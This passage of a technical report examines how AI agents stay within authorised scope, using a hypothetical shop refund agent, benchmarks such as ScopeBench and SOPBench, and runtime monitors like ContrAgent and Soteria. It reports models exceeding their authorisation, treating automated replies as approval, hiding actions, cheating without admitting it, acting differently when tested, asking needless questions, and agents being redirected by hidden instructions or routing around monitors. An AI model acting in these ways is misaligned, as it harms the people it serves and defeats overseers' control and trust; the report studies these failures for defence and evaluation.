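Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. The reply was an automated message to use its best judgement, which Astra sometimes treated as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the message was probably automated. Asking therefore protects the boundary only if someone with authority answers and the agent waits for that answer. If the shop's refund agent sends a $240 claim to a person and gets an automatic "we have received your message", it must not treat that as approval.

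In OpenAI's own test, the same models ranked in the opposite order. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra, Its Most Advanced And Aligned AI Model Yet* (2026) reports that Sol exceeded its scope in 48% of cases when it faced a difficult or impossible task, while Astra never did. OpenAI had modelled this test on an earlier incident, in which its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. The two tests may disagree because a model can get better at avoiding a known kind of violation without getting better at avoiding others, though the tests also differ in other ways. Either way, one test can't establish that a model stays within scope.

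OpenAI later cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking back and, in some tests, didn't accurately disclose what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it found performs much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but is more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

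AISI reported in July 2026 that every model it had tested for cheating had attempted it. Cheating here means taking out-of-scope or forbidden shortcuts to a goal. The models didn't reliably admit to cheating when asked, so an agent's own account is a poor way to find violations.

### Refusing what was in scope

ScopeBench can't detect needless escalation, which Song counts as a separate error. Stopping is correct in every ScopeBench task with a stated scope, so an agent that stopped whenever it saw a scope statement would get a perfect score on those tasks without lowering its score on the unrestricted ones. HiL-Bench penalises useless questions, but all of its tasks have missing information, so it doesn't measure how often an agent asks about a complete request.

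Agents ask too many questions as well as too few. On database tasks, which have four gaps on average, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per task, and about a third were relevant. GPT-5.3-Codex asked one question per task. An instruction to "ask more" might help GPT-5.3-Codex but make Gemini more annoying to use.

Suppose the shop tests two versions of its refund agent on 1,000 claims, of which 900 are in scope and 100 aren't:

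| Version | In-scope claims needlessly escalated | Out-of-scope claims wrongly settled | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | 270 of 900 (30%) | 2 of 100 (2%) | 72.8% |
| Bold | 18 of 900 (2%) | 6 of 100 (6%) | 97.6% |

The bold version is far more accurate overall, but only because most claims are in scope. If a needless escalation costs the shop $4 of an employee's time, the cautious version costs $1,008 more in escalations and prevents four violations. The cautious version is therefore the better choice if an average violation costs more than $252. That is unlikely if the violations are small refunds for items from outside sellers, but quite possible if one of them involves a lamp that gives people electric shocks. The shop needs to know both the needless escalation rate and the violation rate to make this calculation.

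The same choice comes up in training. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B to ask better questions. The model earned 0.3 for each question that found a gap, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and received a final bonus equal to the share of gaps it had found. In a task with four gaps, finding a new one adds 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55. Asking therefore raises the expected reward if the chance of finding a new gap is above 0.1 / (0.55 + 0.1), or about 15%. A shop whose customers give up after two questions would want a higher penalty for useless ones.

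Precision and recall both improved on the 30 held-out tasks in each field. Training on database tasks also helped with programming tasks, and vice versa. Making an agent more or less cautious without improving its judgement only trades one kind of error for the other, but these results suggest that better judgement can reduce both. The results come from one fairly small model, so it's unclear how widely this holds.

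According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, GPT-6.1 Astra, a much larger model, had become less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete, but worse at staying within its authorisation. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it is difficult to balance staying in scope with pushing through obstacles. OpenAI is still investigating the cause, so it isn't clear whether making the model more persistent also made it less restrained.

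### From staged tests to ordinary claims

ScopeBench measures how often an agent breaks its scope when nothing else will achieve the goal. In a shop, most claims have a permitted solution, even if that is just passing the claim on. Caldwell and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper limit for tasks that have a permitted route. This is plausible, but they haven't tested it, and an agent may take a forbidden shortcut because it is quicker.

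How often the refund agent exceeds its scope also depends on what share of claims pressure it to do so. If 2% of claims do, and the agent gives in on 30% of those, it exceeds its scope on six claims in 1,000. The shop has to measure the share of such claims itself, and that share will rise if fraudsters learn that pressure works.

The low success rates in HiL-Bench partly reflect the number of gaps in each task. If an agent has a 61% chance of resolving each of four independent gaps, it resolves all four in 14% of attempts and succeeds at least once in three attempts 36% of the time. That is close to Opus 4.6's 39% success rate on database tasks. A customer's message about a broken lamp usually has at most one gap, so recall is a better guide for the shop than the success rate. But a refund agent that missed 39% of ambiguous messages would often refund the wrong item.

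OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes a simulation closer to ordinary work, based on more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI staff's use of Codex, the company's coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This doesn't contradict AISI's result, because a model can behave better on everyday tasks and worse on a few that push it hard. A shop that tests only ordinary claims would miss the worse behaviour on hard ones.

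A model may also behave differently because it realises it is being tested. Secret codes are typical of hacking contests, so an agent in ScopeBench could treat the task as a game and ignore rules it would respect in real work. It could also be unusually careful because it suspects it is being watched. Caldwell and colleagues can't tell which effect is larger. AISI says test awareness is the main limitation of its simulations, and OpenAI found more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

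Agents have also overstepped their boundaries outside simulations. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* describes a security challenge that AISI ran 122 times with several models. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Most of these actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the rest from GPT-5.6 Sol, both in configurations that customers can't buy. The agents were assigned to get past security measures, so 8% is a poor estimate of how often an agent with three tools and a routine task would overstep.

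## How can a contract be enforced while the agent runs?

The shop can try to enforce its $100 limit in three ways. It can write the limit into the agent's prompt, where the model may overlook or override it. It can have a second language model, called a judge, read each proposed tool call and approve or reject it. Or it can install a runtime monitor, which is ordinary software between the agent and its tools that checks each proposed call against the contract. A monitor always gives the same result on the same trace, but someone must first turn the contract into tests that a program can run.

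A cap inside the payment tool already enforces one rule while the agent runs. A monitor is more useful for rules that involve several tools, such as requiring the agent to read an order before refunding it.

### From a written rule to an automaton

Xiao and colleagues built a monitor called ContrAgent, which starts from true-or-false tests on single tool calls. For example, Call(refund) is true if the agent calls the refund tool, and Num(refund, amount) ≤ 100 is true if the amount is at most $100. Other tests check a tool's result, the caller's permissions, patterns in the agent's messages, or running counts such as the tokens used so far.

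A contract combines these tests into rules about the whole trace, written in linear temporal logic over finite traces. This notation adds symbols for time to ordinary logic: G means "always", F "eventually", X "at the next step" and U "until". "Check the order before refunding" becomes

(¬Call(refund) U Call(read)) ∨ G ¬Call(refund)

which means that the agent makes no refund until it has read the order, or makes no refund at all. "Never refund over $100" becomes

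G (Call(refund) → Num(refund, amount) ≤ 100)

A language model can draft such formulas from a written policy. ContrAgent translates the formulas back into plain language so a person can check them, and it searches for rules that can't all be satisfied at once.

Each formula corresponds to a deterministic finite automaton, a machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states. The automaton for the order rule has three states: "order not read", "order read" and "broken". Reading the order moves it from "order not read" to "order read", where it stays. A refund in the state "order not read" moves it to "broken", and no later call can change that state.

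Suppose the agent handles the broken $64 lamp badly and proposes four calls:

| Proposed call | Order rule | Amount rule | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Refund $64 | Would break: order not read | Holds | Blocked |
| 2. Read order 4417 | Moves to "order read" | Holds | Allowed |
| 3. Refund $240 | Holds | Would break: over $100 | Blocked |
| 4. Refund $64 | Holds | Holds | Allowed |

The monitor checks each call before the tool runs, so it blocks calls 1 and 3 before they pay out any money. It also deletes blocked calls from its record, so the agent can continue without having broken the contract. The agent receives a message that states the rule and, where possible, the step to take instead. A contract can also have the monitor redirect the call to a safer tool or involve a person. Calls 1 and 4 are identical, so a filter that looked at one call at a time would have to treat them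 the same way.

The monitor enforces exactly what the formulas state. As written, the formulas would let the agent read order 4417 and then refund order 4471, or refund $64 twice. To prevent these errors, the shop needs a test that compares the two order numbers and a counter that adds up the refunds.

Duties are harder to enforce than prohibitions. If the agent must send a confirmation after each refund, no unfinished trace breaks the rule, because the confirmation may still come. ContrAgent keeps the duty pending and reminds the agent at the end of the session. If the agent still doesn't send the confirmation, the monitor records a violation but doesn't send the confirmation itself.

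### Separate verdicts for the agent and its surroundings

ContrAgent tracks a contract's assumption and guarantee separately, which gives three verdicts during a run. The verdict is "active" as long as neither is permanently broken, "fail" if the agent breaks the guarantee while the assumption still holds, and "idle" if the assumption breaks. For example, the verdict is "idle" if the policy service returns an invalid limit, and "fail" if a refund exceeds a valid limit.

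ContrAgent can withhold the faulty result from the agent, but it can't undo what the tool has already done. Once a contract's assumption fails, the contract no longer binds the agent, so the shop should put its $100 cap in a separate contract with no assumptions. The cap then applies even when the policy service is down.

### Prompt, judge and monitor compared

Xiao and colleagues compared the three places for a rule on SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service procedures in seven fields, including banking, healthcare and hotels. They ran Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent on 40 tasks from each field and repeated each condition three times. Success is the share of permitted tasks that the agent completes, and safety is the share of forbidden tasks that end without the forbidden action.

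| | No rules | Rules in the prompt | Judge model | Monitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All tasks (success / safety) | 91% / 32% | 64% / 94% | 24% / 98% | 90% / 98% |
| Tasks with 1–2 rules | 93% / 79% | 87% / 100% | 68% / 100% | 78% / 100% |
| Tasks with 5–6 rules | 84% / 29% | 73% / 83% | 12% / 100% | 86% / 100% |
| Tasks with 10 or more rules | 100% / 0% | 18% / 84% | 6% / 96% | 100% / 100% |
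| Median time per task | 1.96 s | +0.91 s | +1.34 s | +0.14 s |

The prompt and the judge prevented most forbidden actions, but they also stopped the agent from doing much of its permitted work, and this got worse with more rules. With ten or more rules, the prompted agent completed only 18% of the permitted tasks. With one or two, however, the prompt was as safe as the monitor and had a higher success rate. The 280 tasks cover five ranges of rule counts and two kinds of task, so each combination averages only 28 tasks.

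The prompt was much less reliable with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The prompted agent's safety fell from 94% to 45%, while the monitored agent's stayed at 98%. The monitored agent's success still fell from 90% to 68%, because blocking a weak agent's wrong actions doesn't make it take the right ones.

Several features of the test favour the monitor. Two of the three researchers are affiliated with Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent grew out of Sponsio's software. SOPBench provides each procedure as a structured tree of conditions, from which the researchers compiled their rules, but a shop would have to write its own. The researchers didn't report results for a prompt and monitor combined, which most shops would probably use.

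The monitor did less well on recorded runs. Xiao and colleagues replayed the same rules over SOPBench traces from 23 models and caught 75.1% of 5,435 unsafe runs, but only 54.7% of the 95 from Gemini 2.5 Flash. They attribute the misses to gaps in the rules, not misread traces. If the monitor had caught only 54.7% of violations in the live test, safety would have been about 69% instead of 98%. The recorded violations may have been harder to catch, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. For 19 of the 23 models, the monitor raised false alarms on fewer than 1% of safe runs.

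Gemini 2.5 Flash dates from 2025, so a newer model might follow a written procedure better. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 on two other customer-service benchmarks. With the policy only in the prompt, Opus broke a rule in 18% of 50 airline tasks and 12% of 114 retail tasks. The paper also tested a judge with four models. On these benchmarks, the change in task completion with the judge ranged from −10.5 to +6 percentage points, so not every judge causes a drop like the one to 24% on SOPBench. But between 9% and 40% of runs with the judge still contained a violation.

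### Checking a plan before the first call

A monitor allows or blocks one call at a time, so it can stop an agent partway through a task. If a customer claims for both the $64 lamp and the $40 vase, the monitor allows the first refund and blocks the second, and a person has to take over a half-paid claim. If the agent had added up the prices first, it could have handed the whole claim to a person.

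He and colleagues address this with Soteria, which makes the agent write a plan before it calls any tool. The plan is a flowchart in a small programming language. Its steps are tool calls, and its branches depend on their results, such as "if the total is at most $100, refund; otherwise, send the claim to a person". A program called Dafny then tries to prove three things about every path through the flowchart:

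- **Tool contracts:** Every call meets the tool's precondition. A plan that might pass a negative amount to the payment tool fails this check.
- **Progress:** The plan can't get stuck. A plan with branches for "under $100" and "over $100" fails because it has no branch for exactly $100.
- **Policy:** Every path obeys the rules. In the paper's example, a plan to cancel a flight reservation checks when the customer booked but not whether the customer has already flown, so Dafny rejects it.

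If a proof fails, the planner receives the reason and can revise the plan up to eight times. It can also build plans from parts that Soteria has already verified, which cover standard procedures. On the airline tasks, 65 of 68 plans passed with these parts, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

A proof about the plan doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it, so Soteria also has a runtime monitor. When the monitor blocks a call, it shows the agent the remaining steps. If Dafny can't verify the whole plan, the agent uses the best partly verified plan, and the monitor catches violations during the run.

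The researchers tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four models and compared it with an unguarded agent and three other enforcement methods. They report no rule violations in any of Soteria's runs. However, they measured violations with the same formulas that the monitor enforces, so the perfect score shows that the monitor works but doesn't establish that the formulas capture the written policy. While auditing the results, they corrected some wrongly encoded rules and added missing ones.

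Task completion is a better test of the plans. Each cell in the table below gives the highest completion rate among the four alternatives, including runs that broke a rule, followed by Soteria's rate. Toolathlon consists of long tasks with files and documents.

| Model | Airline, 50 tasks | Retail, 114 tasks | Toolathlon, 43 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 60% → 60% | 28% → 35% | 12% → 12% |
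| Gemini 3 Flash | 56% → 62% | 42% → 46% | 16% → 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58% → 70% | 39% → 56% | 21% → 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70% → 88% | 54% → 90% | 30% → 19% |

Soteria helped with customer service, especially for the two Claude models. On Toolathlon, it never raised the completion rate and lowered it for both Claude models. But most of the Toolathlon runs completed with the alternatives broke a rule, such as the one requiring the agent to read a file back after writing it. Soteria did best everywhere if only runs that followed the rules are counted.

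It's less clear how much the proofs contribute. When the researchers added Soteria's components one by one on the airline tasks, verification raised the share of rule-abiding successes from 44% to 46% for GPT-5.4-mini and left it at 32% for Gemini 3 Flash. Adding ready-made parts raised these shares to 50% and 38%, and adding the monitor raised them to 60% and 62%. The study didn't test an unverified plan with a monitor, which might do nearly as well.

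Soteria makes a new plan after each customer message, which also raised the cost of an airline task from $0.03 to $0.13 for GPT-5.4-mini and from $0.32 to $0.80 for Opus 4.6. The researchers needed a few hours per benchmark to write and check 24 to 41 formulas. A refund agent with three tools probably has so few sensible plans that the shop could verify one flowchart in advance and reuse it for every claim.

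### Does safety require three layers?

Soteria checks before and during a run. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent needs three separate layers of checks and that no single layer can be enough, however well built.

In their example, a robot in a care home has to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18 and bring water if residents need it. A "user layer" checks the plan against the request and the rules before the robot observes anything, and rejects a route through a bathroom with the cameras on. An "operational layer" checks the current situation and finds that room 15 is closed for a medical procedure. A "functional layer" controls the movement itself, for example by limiting the force of the robot's arm. Each layer has a contract that holds with some probability, and its guarantee serves as the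 next layer's assumption.

The argument depends on when information becomes available. Two runs can have the same request and plan while room 15 is open in one and closed in the other. A check that uses only the request and the plan must return the same result for both, so it must be wrong about one of them. A check made before the robot moves also can't determine whether a resident will step in front of it. This reasoning is sound, and it applies to the shop too. Two customers may send identical messages, one about the shop's own lamp and one about an outside seller's, and no check can distinguish the two claims before somebody reads the orders.

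From this, Bensalem and colleagues conclude that any design with fewer than three independently certified stages must either fail one of their requirements or "implicitly reconstruct" the three stages inside a single component. The second possibility makes the claim much weaker than the title suggests. ContrAgent is one program that checks calls before they run, results when they arrive and unfinished duties at the end. If it worked perfectly, it would count as several hidden layers under their argument. The proof therefore supports checking at several moments, but it doesn't show that engineers have to build separate layers. Bensalem and colleagues reply, reasonably, that hidden boundaries are harder to audit, but a single monitor can also log a separate verdict for each rule, as ContrAgent does.

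Their requirements are also stricter than their reasons justify. They want the user layer to finish before the agent observes anything, because physical actions are hard to reverse. But that reason only supports finishing before the first action with consequences. The refund agent can safely read an order first, and one check just before the payment can then cover both the customer's authority and the state of the order. Three layers also fit a robot better than a refund agent, because a refund is a single call rather than a continuous movement, so the functional layer has no close counterpart in the shop.

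The paper calculates the probability that the whole system is safe as

P(safe) = p_U × p_O|U × p_F|OU

Here p_U is the probability that the user layer's guarantee holds, p_O|U the probability that the operational layer's guarantee holds given that the user layer's does, and p_F|OU the probability that the functional layer's guarantee holds given that both others do. With the paper's illustrative figures, this gives 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 = 0.857. The formula holds for any three events, so it isn't by itself a reason to use three layers. Explicit layers would help only by making the three factors easier to measure.

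Bensalem and colleagues also claim that strengthening one layer can't compensate for a gap in another, but under their own formula it can. If the second factor fell to 0.92 and the third rose to 0.99, the product would rise to 0.865. The formula implies only that the system can't be safer than its weakest layer. They present no experiments, and they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to estimate these probabilities well. The steps of a run depend on one another, and several layers may rely on the same language model and fail together.

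### Violations that only one group could detect

Bhardwaj tested his contracts, which contain hard and soft rules, in 1,980 sessions covering 200 scenarios in seven fields and seven models from six vendors. According to the abstract, agents with a contract detected 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session that agents without one "miss entirely".

An agent without a contract has nothing to detect its violations. If the comparison sessions ran without a detector, they would have scored zero however the agents behaved, so the setup would have guaranteed the result. Similarly, if the shop installed a detector on only half of its refund agents, it could record violations only for that half. To test whether contracts improve behaviour, the shop could run the same detector silently on the other half and compare how many violations each group committed and left unrepaired.

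The reported effect sizes are consistent with this concern. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups, and researchers usually call 0.8 large. Bhardwaj reports values from 6.7 to 33.8. If one group always scores zero and a second group of equal size averages six violations, a value of 33.8 means the second group's standard deviation is only about 0.25. The detector would then have found almost the same number of violations in every session in that group, perhaps because the agents kept breaking the same few rules.

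With the contracts in place, compliance with hard rules ranged from 88% to 100%, so the software didn't prevent every hard violation. The strongest models recovered from every soft violation, but others recovered from as few as 17%. Checking each action took less than 10 milliseconds.

He and colleagues also compared Soteria with alternatives that included these contracts. With the contracts, 52% to 93% of runs had no violations across twelve combinations of model and benchmark. This was better than the unguarded agent in nine combinations and worse in three. The largest gain was from 42% to 86%, for GPT-5.4-mini on Toolathlon. The losses were at most six points, or three airline tasks, and could be due to chance. This isn't a neutral test either, because the researchers were evaluating a competitor to their own method and counted violations of their own formulas.

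### The drift bound

Bhardwaj also wants to limit drift, the gradual departure of an agent from its intended behaviour. His drift score D runs from 0 to 1. It combines the weighted share of broken rules with a measure of how much the agent's recent mix of actions differs from that of a compliant reference session. He assumes that drift changes over time according to

dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW

In this equation, α is the rate at which the agent drifts by itself, γ is the strength with which the contract pulls it back, and σ dW is random noise. The pull grows with the drift until the two balance. This happens when α = γD, so the long-run average is

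D* = α/γ

If the refund agent drifts by 0.02 per step and γ is 0.1, its drift settles around 0.2. Doubling γ would halve that level. In the evaluation, the reported D* was below 0.27.

The mathematics is standard, but α/γ is the average drift, not the maximum. In this model, once drift has settled, it is above α/γ half of the time. A separate formula bounds how often it goes much higher, and that bound depends on σ.

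Agents probably don't follow the equation exactly. It assumes that α and γ stay constant, that the pull is exactly proportional to the drift, and that the noise follows a bell curve. Yet Bhardwaj argues that a language model's variation differs from the well-understood noise of physical sensors. Without a contract, γ is zero and the equation predicts that average drift grows without limit, although the score can't exceed 1. The condition γ > α in his theorem only ensures an average below 1, which the definition of the score already guarantees. A measured average below 0.27 is compatible with the equation but doesn't test it. A test would estimate α and γ from some sessions and use them to predict drift in others.

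The score can also be misleading in the shop. On the evening when 300 customers claim a free lamp, the agent's mix of actions may shift sharply towards refunds, which raises drift even though the agent follows every rule. Drift may also stay low when an agent regularly refunds the wrong item, because its mix of actions may still be normal.

### What a tool-call monitor can't see

A monitor between the agent and its tools can't check whether a permitted call is a good idea. If the agent misreads the photo of an intact lamp, the monitor can still allow every call that follows.

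Runtime checks can catch only some false statements. ContrAgent can search the agent's messages for patterns, so the shop could block "your refund is on its way" unless the payment tool has returned a success result. A rule that looks only for that phrase would miss "you'll see the $64 on your card by Friday". A judge model could recognise both sentences as refund claims, though it would also make mistakes.

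Normally harmless values can also serve a harmful purpose. Xiao and colleagues examined this with AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in emails, calendar entries and other text that an agent reads. They replayed recorded attacks on 22 models and blocked any call with consequences whose target came from such text and wasn't part of the user's task. This reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%. Of the attacks that still succeeded, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some, for example, only distracted the agent or put false information in its answer. The other 18% led the agent to make a harmful call using only legitimate values. In the shop, a hidden instruction might cause the agent to refund the vase instead of the lamp, when both items are in the order and priced under the cap.

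The replay may even overstate the protection. The monitor needed a list of legitimate targets for each task, which the researchers took from the benchmark's reference solutions. A real shop doesn't have the correct solution to a claim in advance. The monitor also identifies untrusted text by comparing values, so it can miss text that the model has rewritten.

Finally, a monitor can check only the calls that pass through it. ContrAgent relies on the surrounding software to report every event correctly. If the refund agent also had a tool for running code, and that tool could reach the payment service, the agent could send money without calling the refund tool. The shop can prevent this by giving the payment credentials only to the refund tool.

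## How is an agent tested against its contract, and when must it be tested again?

A monitor can stop the refund agent from paying $240, but it can't check whether the lamp in a photo is broken. To find out how often the agent gets such decisions right, the shop has to run it on claims whose correct outcomes are already known. It has to run each claim more than once, because the agent may get the same claim right on one run and wrong on another. The results apply only to the deployment tested, so a new model, tool or rule can invalidate them.

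### From a rule to a test

Song places a library of scenarios between a contract's rules and the tests. Each scenario describes a situation in plain language, cites the rules it covers by number and gives the expected outcome. Like the contract, it leaves out technical details, including test data. Each scenario becomes many test cases with specific messages, orders and tool results.

Song requires scenarios of four kinds. For the refund agent, they could include these:

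| Kind | Situation | Rules | Expected outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nominal | A $64 lamp arrived three days ago, and the photo shows a broken base. | R03 | Refund of $64 |
| Boundary | Three customers claim for items that cost $99.99, $100.00 and $100.01. | R04, R08 | Two refunds; a person gets the third claim |
| Failure | The refund history doesn't load, and the customer demands a yes or no anyway. | R06 | No payment and no refusal; the customer hears what the agent couldn't check |
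| Adversarial | A claim for a $240 lamp includes a forged note from the head of customer service that raises the limit to $500. | R04, R08 | A person gets the claim |

The failure scenario follows one of Song's, in which an agent approves product reviews while the service that holds the moderation policy is down. The simulated customer asks whether a review is acceptable, then presses for a best guess. A test that ended after the first answer would miss an agent that correctly abstains at first but guesses when pressed.

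Tuan and Sanyal generate at least two test cases from each regulation, one in which the agent should apply it and one in which it should detect a breach. They add cases just above and below any numerical threshold. They also describe a fault that only realistic data could reveal, because it did not affect unaccented names. An agent on a trial run at a Vietnamese bank processed 27 new customers correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a rule for converting names dropped the accents.

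A language model can write dozens of cases per scenario on the first day. Song uses these cases to find gaps early, but doesn't count them as reference cases until an expert confirms the correct outcome. At least two experts label a sample independently, and if they keep disagreeing, the rule is probably ambiguous. Developers never see some of the confirmed cases, so they can't adjust the prompt to fit them.

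### Simulated tools

The shop can't let a test agent send real money, so it needs stand-ins for the order database and the payment tool. The easiest stand-in plays back recorded results in their original sequence. This fails if a new version of the agent makes its requests in a different sequence. Suppose the old version read the order record first and the refund history second, and the new version does the reverse. The new version requests the history and gets the order record, so the test fails although the agent did nothing wrong.

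Song's stand-ins respond based on the arguments of each call instead. A request for the refund history of order 4417 returns that history whether it is the first call or the fifth. The stand-in must also track changes. If the agent refunds $40 for a vase, the history must include that refund from then on, or the test can't show whether the agent would refund the vase twice.

The stored results come from real traces with personal details removed, and they have to keep the gaps and contradictions of the real records. An agent tested only on tidy order records may do badly on its first gift order. But if the new version requests something no earlier version did, there is no recorded answer, and a simulator has to make one up. Song therefore wants any improvement seen in simulation to be confirmed on a small share of real traffic.

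### Four tiers of tests

Running a language model many times on every case is slow and expensive, so Song divides the tests into four tiers:

| Tier | What runs | Example for the refund agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The ordinary code around the model, with prewritten model outputs | The payment tool must reject a prewritten call for $100.01. |
| 2 | The real model on 5–15% of the cases, including every safety scenario, every scenario for the contract under change and every failure fixed earlier | After an edit to make its messages friendlier, the agent must still pass on claims that mention injuries. |
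| 3 | The real model on all cases, with generated variations, long conversations and attacks | A customer argues for a larger refund over ten messages. |
| 4 | The new version and the current one, side by side on the hidden cases | The new version must meet the threshold for every scenario before it handles real claims. |

Tier 1 takes seconds, needs no model, and includes the automatic check that every rule has a test. Tier 2 runs before engineers accept a change, and a single failed safety case blocks the change. Song rules out using a cheaper model to cut the cost of Tier 2 because models differ in how they follow instructions. Passing with a small model is weak evidence that the agent will pass with the large one that customers will deal with.

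When the agent fails in real use, its owner turns the failure into a permanent test case. Song adds the case to the Tier 4 reference set once engineers have fixed the problem. This is hard to reconcile with keeping that set hidden, because the engineers have already worked to make the agent pass that case. The shop could report results on old failures separately, so that they don't inflate the score on cases nobody has tuned for.

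Song hasn't measured what the tiers cost or how many faults each one catches, and calls a controlled study with a real model the most important next step. A small team doesn't need all four tiers at the start. Song's minimum is one contract, 8–20 scenarios, tests for the code around the model, one repeatable set of simulated runs, and real traces labelled with the contract's version.

### Five kinds of outcome

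A single pass rate treats a needless handover and a leaked address as equal failures. Song instead puts every run into exactly one of five classes, from worst to best:

1. **Prohibited action:** the agent pays $240 without approval.
2. **Incorrect conclusion:** it refunds the vase when the lamp broke.
3. **Avoidable abstention:** it passes a clear $64 claim to a person.
4. **Appropriate abstention:** it passes on a message about an electric shock.
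5. **Correct resolution:** it refunds $64 for the broken lamp.

Unlike in the contract, "abstention" here also covers escalating and asking a question. The shop tolerates no prohibited actions, and it limits avoidable abstentions so that an agent can't pass by sending every claim to a person.

Song uses an invented release of the product-review agent, with invented numbers, to illustrate the danger of a single total. A developer edits the prompt because the agent sends too many angry but harmless reviews to a person. The test set has 200 cases, and a case passes only if all five runs succeed.

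| | Current version | Edited prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated total | 91.0% | 93.5% |
| Ordinary reviews handled correctly | 114 of 120 | 119 of 120 |
| Unclear reviews or outdated policy handled correctly | 38 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| Needless handovers | 10 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Reviews published with personal data | 0 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

The stated total rises by 2.5 points, but the agent starts publishing customers' email addresses. The four groups for the edited prompt add up to 191 passes, or 95.5%, so the stated total is too low and the rise is larger than stated. Under Song's rules, the three leaks block the release at Tier 2 whatever the total is.

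The next candidate adds an instruction that the rule on personal data comes before any judgement of tone. In the example, it leaks nothing and still hands over only two reviews unnecessarily. Software can search for such edits, and Song keeps an edit only if results worsen in no group of scenarios, improve in at least one, and include no prohibited action. The software may not change the acceptance criteria, since loosening them would be the easiest way to pass.

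To decide whether a new version is better or just lucky, Song uses McNemar's test, which ignores all cases on which the two versions agree. If *a* cases pass only with the new version and *b* only with the old one, the test statistic is

χ² = (|a − b| − 1)² / (a + b)

Suppose a new refund agent gains 12 cases and loses three. The result is 64/15, or about 4.3, which is above the usual threshold of 3.84, so the improvement is unlikely to be luck. But the test gives every case the same weight. If the three lost cases involve customers with electric shocks, the shop shouldn't use the new version, even though its overall improvement is statistically significant.

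### Passing every time

For a set of test cases, pass^k is the share on which all k trials succeed, and Song uses three to five trials. If every trial succeeds independently with probability p, the expected result is p^k. An agent that gets each claim right 95% of the time therefore has a pass^5 of

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

That would fall far short of the 95% threshold in the refund agent's acceptance criteria. To have a 95% chance of passing all five trials, the agent has to succeed about 99% of the time on each one.

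The 77% figure holds only if all cases are equally hard. If the agent always succeeds on 95 cases out of 100 and always fails on the other five, its average and its pass^5 are both 95%. The shop can compare the two figures to see whether failures are concentrated in a few cases or scattered across many. Engineers can study five claims that always fail and perhaps fix them with one new instruction. Scattered failures are harder to fix because the agent usually handles each claim correctly.

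### What a clean test proves

Song sets the bar for safety rules at 100% over all trials. Meeting it doesn't mean that the agent never breaks those rules. If the true violation rate is v, the probability of seeing no violation in n independent runs is

(1 − v)ⁿ

With v = 1%, this falls below 5% at n = 299. After 299 independent clean runs, the shop can claim with 95% confidence that the agent breaks the rule in fewer than 1% of such cases. A claim of fewer than one in 1,000 takes 2,995 clean runs. To allow for one violation during the test, the shop needs 473 runs for the 1% claim.

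In Song's example, the rule on personal data has 20 cases, and the current version passes each of them five times. That makes 100 clean runs, but five runs of one case aren't five independent pieces of evidence. An agent that recognises an email address once will probably recognise the same address again. How much the 100 runs prove depends on the correlation between repeats. A standard approximation from survey statistics divides the number of runs by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where ρ is that correlation:

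| Correlation between repeats | Equivalent independent runs | Highest violation rate still compatible with the result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (fully independent) | 100 | 3.0% |
| 0.5 | 33 | 8.6% |
| 1 (repeats add nothing) | 20 | 13.9% |

The shop can't tell from a clean result which row applies, because it would need to see some violations to know whether they cluster in the same cases. Even in the best row, "100% over five trials" on 20 cases is consistent with a violation in one run out of 33. An agent with a true violation rate of 1% would pass this test 37% of the time if the runs were independent, and more often if they weren't.

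The bar still makes sense as a rule for blocking releases, since one observed leak is reason enough to stop. But to estimate a rate, the shop should run 300 different messages about injuries once each instead of 60 messages five times each. At the refund agent's limit of $0.50 per run, this would cost at most $150. Finding 300 different messages is harder. A language model can write 300 variations of one message, but they will resemble one another much as repeats do, so old complaints from the shop's archive would be better.

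The figure also holds only for cases like those in the sample. If one real claim in 1,000 mentions an injury and the agent mishandles 1% of those, it makes this mistake about once in 100,000 claims. If it mishandles 13.9%, it makes the mistake about 14 times in the same number of claims. Whether the shop needs the larger test depends on how many claims it handles and on the harm one mishandled injury claim could cause.

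Hsu and colleagues recommend more repeats where results vary or errors are costly, but they list the right number among their open questions.

### Right result, wrong procedure

Most benchmarks score only the outcome of a run. τ²-bench, for example, simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. An agent gets the full reward if the database ends up in the right state and the customer has received the right information, whatever steps the agent took.

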